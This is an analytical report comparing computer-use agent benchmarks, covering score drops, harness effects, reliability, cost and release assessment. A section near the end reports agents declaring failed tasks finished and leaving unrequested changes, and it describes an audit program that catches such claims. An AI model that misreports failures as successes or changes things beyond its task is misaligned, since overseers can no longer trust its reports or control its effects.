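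Of the newer tests, only OS-Omni has a human baseline. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has 300 tasks: 48 each on Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, and 12 that move work between a phone and a desktop. As in OSWorld, scripts check the final state. People with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks before averaged 77.3%, taking 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task. That is about three seconds per step, so the count must include very small actions. The time per task is less than twice OSWorld's median of 112 seconds.

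The tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), released in June, are far longer. Its 108 workflows take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to follow a PDF guide, match receipts in an email account with charges at a bank, find employee details in an earlier report, and deal with a new email that arrives partway through. The benchmark checks about 27 points per task. Its leaderboard gives two figures, which differ widely. Full completion is the share of tasks in which every check passes, while the partial score also gives credit for partly finished tasks. Epoch AI charts full completion, which is the closer equivalent of a success rate on the original OSWorld. Two annotators solved each task to confirm that it was possible, but XLANG Lab doesn't give a human success rate.

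| Model | Weights | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer | OSWorld-Pro | OS-Omni | OSWorld 2.0, full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | open | 52.3% | 5.7% | – | – | – |
| EvoCUA-8B | open | 46.1% | 10.9% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 41.8% | 7.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open | 56.2% | 32.3% | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 73.1% | 58.8% | – | – | 4.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 75.2% | – | 28.9% | – | 4.6% |
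| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 63.9% | – | 10.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open | 84.3% | – | 32.1% | 1.2% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 75.0% | 68.3% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 83.4% | – | 77.7% | – | 20.6% |

*Models with an OSWorld-Verified score. The OSWorld 2.0 results are those at launch, with 500 steps. OS-Omni allows 300 steps on most tasks. Wang and colleagues list MiniMax M3 as open-weight.*

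Some newer models have no OSWorld-Verified score. On OSWorld-Pro, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next had the best open-weight score, 55.1%, and Kimi K3 scored 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, slightly below the older Opus 4.8. On OS-Omni, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68.5%.

Scores could drop because the models were trained mostly on applications similar to OSWorld's, because the newer tasks are longer, or because the harnesses do not suit the models. The four tests differ enough that comparing them shows roughly where each explanation applies.

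### Unfamiliar programs and desktops

Task length cannot explain the drops on OpenComputer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 31.5 steps per task there, close to the average of about 30 that XLANG Lab gives for the original OSWorld. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored only a ninth as high on OpenComputer as on OSWorld-Verified, and EvoCUA-8B about a quarter as high. Kimi K2.6 scored four fifths as high, and GPT-5.4 nine tenths.

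Stricter grading accounts for some of the difference. EvoCUA-8B passed 38.1% of the individual checks but completed only 10.9% of the tasks, because one missed requirement fails the whole task. Most OSWorld tasks, by contrast, have a single goal. Grading errors are too rare to matter much, since the scripts' results differed from people's judgments on only about 6% of attempts.

GUI-Owl and EvoCUA were trained on large numbers of generated desktop tasks, which covered the programs in OSWorld. Comparing them with Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model of similar size, shows whether the benefit of this training carried over to other software, such as that in OpenComputer. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B led Qwen3.5-9B by 10.5 points on OSWorld-Verified but trailed it by 2.1 points on OpenComputer. EvoCUA-8B's lead fell only from 4.3 points to 3.1.

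Specialized training does not fully explain the declines, however, because Qwen3.5-9B also fell, from 41.8% to 7.8%. The larger Qwen3.5-27B kept more than half of its score, perhaps because its size again helped with varied software.

OSWorld-Pro includes 117 "Diversity" tasks, which involve applications that other benchmarks rarely cover, such as Archive Manager and LibreOffice Draw. Its 109 "Coordination" tasks require at least four applications each. Its 79 "Robustness" tasks run on versions of Linux such as Fedora, Alpine and AlmaLinux, or with graphical interfaces such as Xfce and LXQt, whereas OSWorld uses only Ubuntu with its standard interface, GNOME.

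| Model | Weights | Diversity | Coordination | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 81.2% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 76.1% | 70.6% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | open | 66.7% | 58.7% | 32.9% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 46.2% | 43.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open | 43.6% | 33.9% | 12.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 40.2% | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 20.5% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

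*OSWorld-Pro, September 2026.*

Qwen3.8-27B completed ten of the 79 Robustness tasks, which use unfamiliar versions of Linux, and Qwen3.6-27B completed none. These tasks might simply be harder than the Diversity tasks, but the closed models' scores fell much less between the two sets. The average of all eight closed models in the test fell from 76.4% on Diversity to 67.3% on Robustness, while the average of the six open models fell from 41.6% to 13.5%. The odds of success (successes per failure) fell by about a third for the closed models and nearly four fifths for the open ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers have little commercial reason to train on rare versions of Linux, so the models have to generalize from Ubuntu, which the closed models do much better.

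The models show the same weakness with unfamiliar applications on OS-Omni. Its web tasks all run in a browser on the same Ubuntu system as its Linux tasks, but they use applications that Shen and colleagues built for the benchmark, including a shop, a bank and an image editor. Only two of the 48 Linux tasks use these applications. Most of the others use existing programs, several of which also appear in OSWorld, such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and GIMP.

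| Model | Linux | Web | Windows | macOS | iOS | Android | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 70.8% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 81.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 87.5% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 77.1% | 66.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62.5% | 22.9% | 22.9% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 41.7% | 30.4% |
| GLM-5.3-753B | 68.8% | 45.8% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 8.3% | 23.5% |
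| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 20.8% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 31.3% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

*OS-Omni, November 2026, screenshots only, 300 steps. The average also includes the 12 cross-platform tasks, which allow 300 to 650 steps.*

Kimi K3 is open-weight. The scores for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-753B count as open-weight results only if the models' developers have published the checkpoints tested. Qwen3.8-Max's score comes from Alibaba's closed hosted version.

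People found the web tasks about as easy as the Linux tasks. GPT-6 Astra also scored about the same on both, but Kimi K3 scored 25 points lower on the web tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash almost 40 points lower. With 48 tasks in each set, these drops are about 2.6 and 4.3 standard errors. Since the operating system is the same, the unfamiliar applications are the most likely cause.

Results on other operating systems are also low. *CUA-Master* (2026) measured Qwen3.8-27B at 54.4% on WindowsAgentArena and 39.2% on a Mac benchmark. UI-Mate-27B scored 8.8 points higher on WindowsAgentArena in the same tests, although Alibaba's OSWorld-Verified score for Qwen3.8-27B is higher than UI-Mate-27B's.

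These results are consistent with open models having been trained mostly on Ubuntu and a limited range of programs. They do not show that developers were targeting OSWorld's tasks, because developers may have chosen Ubuntu for convenience, which would have had the same effect on the scores.

### Longer tasks

A small difference in reliability per subgoal becomes a large one over a long task. Suppose that an agent completes each subgoal with probability s and makes no further progress after its first failure. It then completes a task of n subgoals with probability sⁿ, and the average share of subgoals it completes is

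s(1 − sⁿ) / [n(1 − s)].

Qwen3.8-27B completed 32.1% of OSWorld-Pro's tasks. With an average of n = 9.2 subgoals per task, that implies a probability of s ≈ 0.88 of completing each subgoal it reached. At that rate, the model should have completed about 56% of all subgoals, and Wang and colleagues measured 54.9%. For Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives s ≈ 0.97 and predicts 86%, compared with a measured 85.6%. A difference of about 9 points in s is therefore enough to produce a difference of almost 44 points in task completion. The two models' completion rates would be much closer on tasks with a single subgoal, as most OSWorld tasks have.

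The formula does not fit every model. It predicts that GPT-5.6 Sol would complete 85% of the subgoals, but the model completed 93.1%, so it must often have carried on after missing one. Task length also cannot explain the results on unfamiliar versions of Linux, unless those tasks are much longer than the others.

Most of Qwen3.8-27B's individual actions were good, but it had trouble finishing tasks. Of its steps aimed at a feasible subgoal, 80.0% made progress, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.9%. On the feasible subgoals it failed, it took an average of 12.3 steps, while MiniMax M3 took 64.3 and still finished fewer tasks.

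OSWorld 2.0 shows most clearly that agents do worse on longer tasks. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in XLANG Lab's comparison fully completed a task that takes more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually click and write code well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked the user, and failed to check their work.

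Each open model completed five of the 108 tasks. MiniMax M3 earned no credit on 45% of the tasks, often because it kept switching between clicking and programming.

Many of the open models' attempts seem to have run out of steps. According to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Kimi K2.6's partial score rose almost in proportion to the step limit, from 7.1% with 150 steps to 14.4% with 300 and 22.1% with 500. MiniMax M3's rose from 8.2% to 22.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.7% with 150 steps and stopped improving at 49.5%, but it could perform several actions per step, while the open models performed one at a time. A higher limit or the ability to combine actions would probably have raised the open models' scores.

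Scores have risen quickly since June.

| Model | Weights | Date | Tasks | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | June 2026 | 108 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | open | June 2026 | 108 | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | June 2026 | 108 | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Kimi K3 | open | by September 2026 | 108 | – | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | undated | 108 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
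| GPT-6 Astra | closed | October 2026 | 82 | 46.3% | 75.7% |
| Kimi K3 | open | October 2026 | 82 | 22.0% | 59.2% |

*OSWorld 2.0. The June and September results had 500 steps. Claude Opus 5's result comes from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* page. The October results are from OpenGCUA, which used only the tasks that need no internet access and let the models write code.*

Kimi K3 fully completed 18 of 82 tasks (22.0%), the highest rate in these sources for a model with confirmed open weights. This is close to the best closed-model result from June, four months earlier, but the two runs used different tasks and harnesses. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports full-completion rates of 18.5% for Qwen-CUA and 21.2% for the larger Qwen-CUA-Max, with partial scores of 48.4% and 53.3%. These count as open-weight results only if the models' weights are public.

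Among smaller models, CUA-Master-27B scored 36.9 and UI-Mate-27B, whose weights are public, scored 24.0. These scores probably include credit for partly finished tasks, because fully completing 24% of tasks would put UI-Mate-27B ahead of Claude Opus 4.8's launch result. On OSWorld-Verified, CUA-Master-27B scores 80.2% and UI-Mate-27B scores about 77.6%.

The newest scores also come from slightly different versions of the test. Steel.dev's *osworld 2* leaderboard lists 41.7% full completion and a 77.9% partial score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. A gap of a few points between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

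### Harnesses that do not suit a model

Unfamiliar software and long tasks can explain why Kimi K3 scored 50.0% on OS-Omni's Linux tasks and 22.0% overall, but they do not plausibly explain why the Qwen models almost always failed. Qwen3.8-27B completed four of the 300 tasks, three on iOS and one on macOS. It failed all 48 Linux tasks and all 48 Windows tasks. If its true success rate on the Linux tasks were even 10%, the chance of failing all of them would be 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. The same model completed 43.6% of OSWorld-Pro's Diversity tasks and more than half of the tasks in WindowsAgentArena.

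*OpenGCUA* reports partial scores of 46.9% for Qwen3.8-Max and 40.7% for Kimi K3 on the offline tasks of OSWorld 2.0, when the models used only the graphical interface. On OS-Omni's Linux tasks, Qwen3.8-Max completed 6.3% and Kimi K3 completed 50.0%. The change of tasks alone is unlikely to explain so large a reversal.

According to its appendices, *OS-Omni* sends each model the current screenshot and the three most recent steps. On desktops, the model must answer with a short comment and one block of Python code, which may control the mouse and keyboard but may not use the clipboard or run shell commands. Every model gets the same prompt on a given platform, and Shen and colleagues describe no adjustments for particular models.

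One possible problem is that the harness misreads the scale of a model's coordinates. Some models give a position in pixels, and others use a fixed scale, such as 0 to 1,000. On that scale, (500, 500) is the middle of the screen, but a harness that reads it as pixels would click well to the left of the middle on a 1920 × 1080 screen. Almost every click would miss, even if the model had located the button correctly.

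The prompts differ in how they specify coordinates. The Android prompt specifies pixels, the iOS prompt shows positions as fractions of the screen, and the desktop prompts require only that the model base its coordinates on the screenshot. Qwen3.8-Max did best on Android, where it beat Kimi K3 by almost 15 points, and it matched Kimi K3 on iOS. It did badly on Linux, Windows, macOS and the web. A misunderstanding about scale would produce this pattern, but Qwen3.8-Max also completed three of the 12 cross-platform tasks, which run on a desktop. That would be very difficult if nearly all its desktop clicks had missed.

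Time limits are another possible explanation. A step that takes longer than 180 seconds can end the attempt, and Qwen3.8-Max writes a lot before it acts. On one spreadsheet task in *OpenGCUA*, it produced about 93,000 tokens of reasoning over 37 steps, while GPT-6 Astra needed about 1,500 tokens. Shen and colleagues recommend that testers publish the share of invalid runs, the share of timeouts and the average number of steps. Their own results table omits these figures, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

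The evidence suggests a problem with the harness but doesn't show what it is. The 1.2% is weak evidence of what Qwen3.8-27B can do until someone reruns the Qwen models with the settings Alibaba recommends. The 32.1% from OSWorld-Pro is better evidence, because Wang and colleagues tested only models that have a published OSWorld harness.

Only 39.0% of MiniMax M3's clicks in OSWorld-Pro advanced a subgoal, compared with 78.2% of its keyboard actions. In one case, it tried to close a window and missed the button. M3 could hardly have scored 75.2% on OSWorld-Verified if it always clicked this poorly, so something other than its general ability may have interfered. Qwen3.8-27B, at 82.7%, did not have this problem.

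OpenComputer has a possible example among the closed models. Gemini 3 Flash had no desktop action format of its own in that test, so Wei and colleagues asked it to write its actions in Qwen's format. It completed 16.4% of the tasks, half as many as Qwen3.5-27B.

### How much a better harness recovers

OpenGCUA compares two harnesses and shows how much a change of harness can raise a low score. In the conventional harness, a model can send several clicks and keystrokes at once, but it must choose them all before it learns the result of the first. In the new one, it writes a short program that can click, run shell commands, repeat an action and react to results. For example, one program copied an email draft from the screen, compared it with the saved text and clicked "Send" only after finding that they matched. The model also decides when it needs a new screenshot and keeps its own list of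 unfinished work.

| Model | Full completion, conventional | Full completion, new | Partial score, conventional | Partial score, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.6% | 46.3% | 67.1% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 36.6% | 60.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 17.1% | 28.9% | 46.9% | 64.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 15.9% | 22.0% | 40.7% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 14.6% | 29.3% | 29.6% | 64.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.5% | 26.8% | 28.0% | 57.7% |
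| Average of all eight models | 19.8% | 31.2% | 45.3% | 64.9% |

*OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks, October 2026. The average also includes Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash.*

The weakest models gained the most from the new harness. GLM-5.3-Flash's partial score more than doubled, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 39 points to 18. Ranking the models on the conventional harness alone would have greatly underestimated some of them.

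Shell access accounted for about 70% of the improvement in the four models that the OpenGCUA team also tested with the graphical interface and shell commands but without the new program format. These models' average partial score was 41.3% with the graphical interface alone, 57.4% with shell commands added and 64.2% with the full system. The rest of the improvement came from the program format and the other changes, whose individual effects were mostly too small to tell apart in single runs.

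This limits what OpenGCUA can explain about the other tests. It shows that a screen-only harness hides much of what a model can do on a computer, but it doesn't show that the harness kept the models from clicking well. OS-Omni forbids shell commands on purpose because it tests whether agents can work from the screen on any platform. A model that needs the shell to do well would score low there even with a perfectly adapted harness.

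Terminal access does not fully replace the graphical interface. Wei and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ways on 343 OpenComputer tasks, selected because an agent can do them from a terminal. It completed 73.0% through the graphical interface and 67.2% from the terminal, though the terminal runs took less than a quarter of the time.

Large differences between models remain even with a better harness. When all models used the same harness for four tasks on real Macs, GPT-6 Astra completed all four, Qwen3.8-Max three and Qwen3.8-Flash two, although four tasks are too few for a firm ranking. On OSWorld 2.0, with the new harness, the gap between the open-weight Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra narrowed from 26 points to 17 in partial score but widened from 21 to 24 in full completion.

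## What the rates imply for software run without supervision

Alibaba reports that Qwen3.8-27B has an 84.3% success rate on OSWorld-Verified. If results on different tasks are independent, an agent with that rate has a 0.843¹⁰, or 18%, chance of completing ten tasks in a row. By the same calculation, the students who set OSWorld's human baseline would have a 4% chance. But a person who gets stuck at work can say so or ask a colleague, while an unsupervised agent has to detect its own failures.

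Suppose an agent completes 84.3% of 15-step tasks, every step has to succeed, and steps fail independently. Each step then succeeds 98.9% of the time (0.843^(1/15)), and the agent would complete about 46% of 68-step tasks. Tasks of this length are realistic, since Shen and colleagues found that people took 67.5 steps on average in OS-Omni. To complete 99% of 68-step tasks, an agent could fail only about one step in 6,800.

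The step calculation doesn't account for recovery from errors, so the 46% is probably too low. On OSWorld-Pro, a fifth of Qwen3.8-27B's steps toward feasible subgoals made no progress, and it would complete almost no tasks if every such step caused the whole task to fail. The 84.3% already includes recoveries on short tasks, but a longer task can give the agent more time to notice a mistake.

The 46% estimate is also too low because it leaves out tasks the agent always fails. Suppose the agent always completes 84.3% of tasks and always fails the rest, perhaps because they need a program it can't use. It would still complete longer tasks in the programs it can use, so the overall rate could stay near 84.3%. The 18% chance of completing ten randomly chosen tasks would not change. A second attempt would raise the success rate to 97.5% if failures were independent, but it wouldn't help with tasks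 the agent always fails.

The calculation also leaves out the extra difficulty of long tasks, so the 46% is too high. *OSExpert* (2026) attributes agents' low success rates on long tasks to cascading errors, in which one mistake leads to others.

### How often agents succeed every time

Repeated runs show how far failures cluster in the same tasks. In November 2026, Ying, Shi and colleagues (*Coati*) ran their phone agent three times on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, within the official step limits. It averaged 86.5% success and solved 95 tasks (81.9%) in all three runs. If every task had had the same 86.5% chance of success in each run, it would have solved only about 65% of them all three times. The agent used the closed model Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the task details were the same in each run, so open-weight agents facing varied tasks may be less consistent.

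Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues made the same comparison on OSWorld, for both open and closed models, in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

| Model | Weights | Average success rate | Succeeded in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 70.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | closed | 57.6% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with Agent S3 | open | 32.9% | 22.2% |
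| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | open | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| OpenCUA | open | 22.6% | 12.5% |

*OSWorld, April 2026. Models without the Agent S3 framework ran with the benchmark's default scripts.*

Some of the inconsistency comes from randomness in how a model generates text. Removing it raised OpenCUA's three-run rate to 18.0% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's to 16.6%. Unclear instructions also contribute. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state what the grading script required, GPT-5's three-run rate rose from 45.4% to 57.6%, though Kimi K2.5's rose only to 38.2%. Kimi reached 63.4% when a simulated user explained each failure and allowed up to five retries. That improvement depends on someone who knows the right result, and an unsupervised agent has no such person to correct it.

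The most extensive repeated test uses business software that agents operate through direct tool calls instead of a screen. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 tasks, such as changing a booking or granting an employee access to an application.

| Model | Weights | Average success rate | Tasks passed 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
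| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open | 51.7% | 38 | 54 |

*Business workflows through tool calls, August 2026, 507 tasks.*

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same average, but the number of tasks Astra passed on every attempt was more than three times Kimi K3's. Qwen3.8-27B passed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 7.5% in all 20 attempts. (The paper's 20-run measure is higher, at 10.9%, because it also partly counts tasks passed 18 or 19 times.) Someone choosing which jobs to hand over can use a few trial runs to identify most of the tasks Astra can be trusted with, but Qwen3.8-27B may well fail a task later that it passed in a trial.

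A stable total score can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. In *ComponentBench*, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result the second time.

### When an agent reports a failed task as done

A failure does less harm if the agent reports it. Ying and colleagues counted false completions, which are tasks the agent declared finished but that failed AndroidWorld's check. These made up 5.4% of Coati's declared completions, 7.5% of Midscene's and 14.5% of FinalRun's. All three agents used the same closed model. Coati had 16 false completions in 348 attempts, about a third of its failures.

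Coati audits these claims with a program that records what changed on the screen after each action, keeps the last result screen from every app, and has a model compare this evidence with the request. In three trials, the audit rejected 61 claims. The agent then solved 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures. Without the audit, 8.0% of declared completions were false, but that figure comes from one trial and differs from the rate with the audit by only about one standard error.

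The audit's accuracy depends on its evidence. In one run, the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". It hid one of six and reported the task as finished, and an early version of the audit accepted this because the other five were further down the page. Coati now records whether a repeated action reached the end of the list.

Other studies found that agents report a larger share of their failures as successes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports a rate of 75.8% on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps that agents complete by writing code. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% across models and was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed success after little exploration. Li and colleagues found that 85% of failed attempts at their business tasks ended with an ordinary closing message. In 43%, the agent had also left changes that nobody asked for.

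If these shares applied to an agent with an 84.3% success rate, it would report between a third and three quarters of its failures as successes. In 100 tasks, that would be about 5 to 12 failures, or 6% to 12% of all the tasks it reported as successes.

### How long a task an agent can complete

METR, a research organisation, measures an AI agent's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, which were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes. Both were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind.

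The computer-use estimate is uncertain because METR had only overall OSWorld scores. It used the formula

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR assumed that β was 0.6, as in its software tests. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8.

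The same formula gives rough estimates of current horizons. METR divides OSWorld's human times by the human success rate, which raises the median from 112 seconds to 155. If every task took that long, Qwen3.8-27B's 84.3% would imply a horizon of about 18 minutes. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person 1.6 hours, Kimi K3's full-completion rate of 22.0% implies about 22 minutes, and the closed Claude Opus 5's 44.3% implies about 74 minutes. These estimates treat all tasks as equally long and come from different harnesses, so they could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

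Unsupervised work requires far more than a 50% success rate. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth. An 18-minute horizon at 50% would therefore be less than four minutes at 80% and about five seconds at 99%. The five-second figure is only an illustration. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. OSWorld cannot establish 99% reliability either, because about 10% of its tasks contain serious errors.

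METR's 2026 updates cover software only. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task collection from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take at least eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and still refers readers to the earlier study for other fields.

A time horizon may also describe computer use less well than it describes programming. Of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* that take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. Some short tasks require close attention to the screen, a difficulty that human completion time does not measure.

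### Cost and suitable jobs

Some open-weight models are much cheaper per attempt, but not all. Wang and colleagues calculated the cost of the text and images each model processed in OSWorld-Pro. Dividing that cost by the success rate gives the cost per completed task.

| Model | Weights | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | open | 55.1% | $0.20 | $0.36 |
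| Qwen3.8-27B | open | 32.1% | $0.15 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 74.4% | $0.51 | $0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | closed | 76.4% | $2.47 | $3.23 |
| MiniMax M3 | open | 28.9% | $1.04 | $3.60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 75.7% | $3.36 | $4.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 74.8% | $9.56 | $12.78 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 39.3% | $5.51 | $14.02 |

*OSWorld-Pro, September 2026. The last column assumes that failures cost nothing beyond the attempt.*

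Kimi K3 is expensive because it writes about 126,000 tokens per task, eight times as many as Qwen3.8-27B.

In practice, the cost of checking and correcting the work usually matters more than these prices. Suppose a person could do the task for h dollars, the agent costs a per attempt and succeeds with probability p, and someone checks each result for v and redoes the failures. The agent saves money if

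a + v < ph.

For a ten-minute task at $30 an hour, h is $5. With the OSWorld-Pro figures, Qwen3.8-27B saves money if checking takes less than about 3 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Luna does if it takes less than about 6. Luna is the better choice here even though each attempt costs three times as much.

If nobody checks its work, the agent saves money only if a + (1 − p)L < h, where L is the average cost of a failure. With an 84.3% success rate and the same $0.15 per attempt, L must be below about $31. A mislabelled file probably costs less than that and a payment to the wrong supplier more. The calculation somewhat understates the agent's savings because it assumes the person never makes a mistake.

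Speed matters less when nobody is waiting for the result. *OSExpert* found that agents took 5 to 50 times as long as human experts, although the fastest closed agents have since matched the speed of OSWorld's students. Unsupervised agents can also waste time on impossible requests. In OSWorld-Pro, Qwen3.8-27B spent an average of 32.7 steps on impossible subgoals, compared with 9.5 for Claude Opus 5.

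The jobs most suitable for an unsupervised agent are easy to check, easy to undo and frequently repeated. If an agent copies invoice amounts into a spreadsheet, a program can compare their sum with a known total. If it tests new software in a virtual machine, the tester can restore the machine afterwards. When a job is repeated, the user needs to find the agent's weaknesses only once, and the agent can reuse what it has learned. Coati needed 14 to 19 steps to find a page deep in an unfamiliar app, but only six or seven once it had stored the route, and all nine later runs succeeded.

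Repeated work should be split into separate runs. If an agent handles each of 50 receipts correctly 98% of the time, a single run that must get all 50 right succeeds 36% of the time. Fifty separate runs produce about 49 correct receipts and leave one to redo. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested long repetitive jobs as single tasks. People completed 82.6% of them, the closed GPT-5.4 completed 11.5%, and the open-weight OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-7B completed none.

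Payments, deletions, changes to access rights and messages to customers are poor candidates for unsupervised agents because one wrong action can do lasting harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's session. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. For these tasks, an agent can prepare the work and leave the final action to a person.

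### Will agents soon work alone?

METR's 2025 study suggests that even in fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, time horizons could grow to days or weeks within five years. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that their forecasts of software engineering progress for all of 2026 already seemed much too conservative the month after they were made.

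Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* argues that time horizons overstate how much work AI can take over. They vary by orders of magnitude between tasks and depend heavily on the reliability required, which helps explain why people still do many jobs that take less than an hour. One of its examples was OSWorld, where the best systems then scored just over 40%. Scores have since doubled, which weakens the example. But *Desktop-Delta Bench* noted in July 2026 that systems with high scores on OSWorld-Verified still scored low on OSWorld 2.0. METR itself expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because tasks that are cheap to run and grade are also easy to train on.

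Much of the disagreement depends on whether reliability improves along with average scores. METR expects it to, since its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. The business tests offer some support for this. Of 507 tasks, Qwen3.6-27B passed 12 in all 20 attempts, and Qwen3.8-27B passed 38. GPT-6 Astra passed 231 and the older GPT-5.4 passed 128, even though Astra's average was 7 points lower. Reliability is improving, but an open model that passes only 38 of the tasks every time is still far from running a business application alone.

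### Why one assessment at release is not enough

If a closed model turns out to be more capable than expected, its developer can withdraw it or add safeguards, but no developer can recall published weights. H Company can remove a model from its own service, but it cannot delete the copies of Holo4 that people have downloaded.

A test at release also measures only what the weights can do at that point. OpenCUA's training, for example, raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 5.0% to 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified. If a rule had restricted models that score above 40%, the original model would have passed, and its weights would already have been public when the trained version exceeded the limit.

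Such training need not take many tasks or much hardware. Li and colleagues raised Qwen3.6-27B's average on their business tasks from 32.9% to 53.2% with 168 training tasks and 16 graphics processors, by training only a small set of added parameters. Training all of Qwen3.8-27B's parameters on 187 tasks raised its average from 51.7% to 60.8%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks but used the same test system, so the gains may be smaller on other software. New harnesses can also raise scores without changing the weights.

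To estimate what a model will eventually do, an assessor should train it further before release, test it with the best available harness, and leave a margin for later improvements. Retesting the strongest modified versions every few months would show how far that margin has shrunk. These retests would come too late to stop the release, but they would give companies time to require confirmation for payments and restrict what automated accounts can do.
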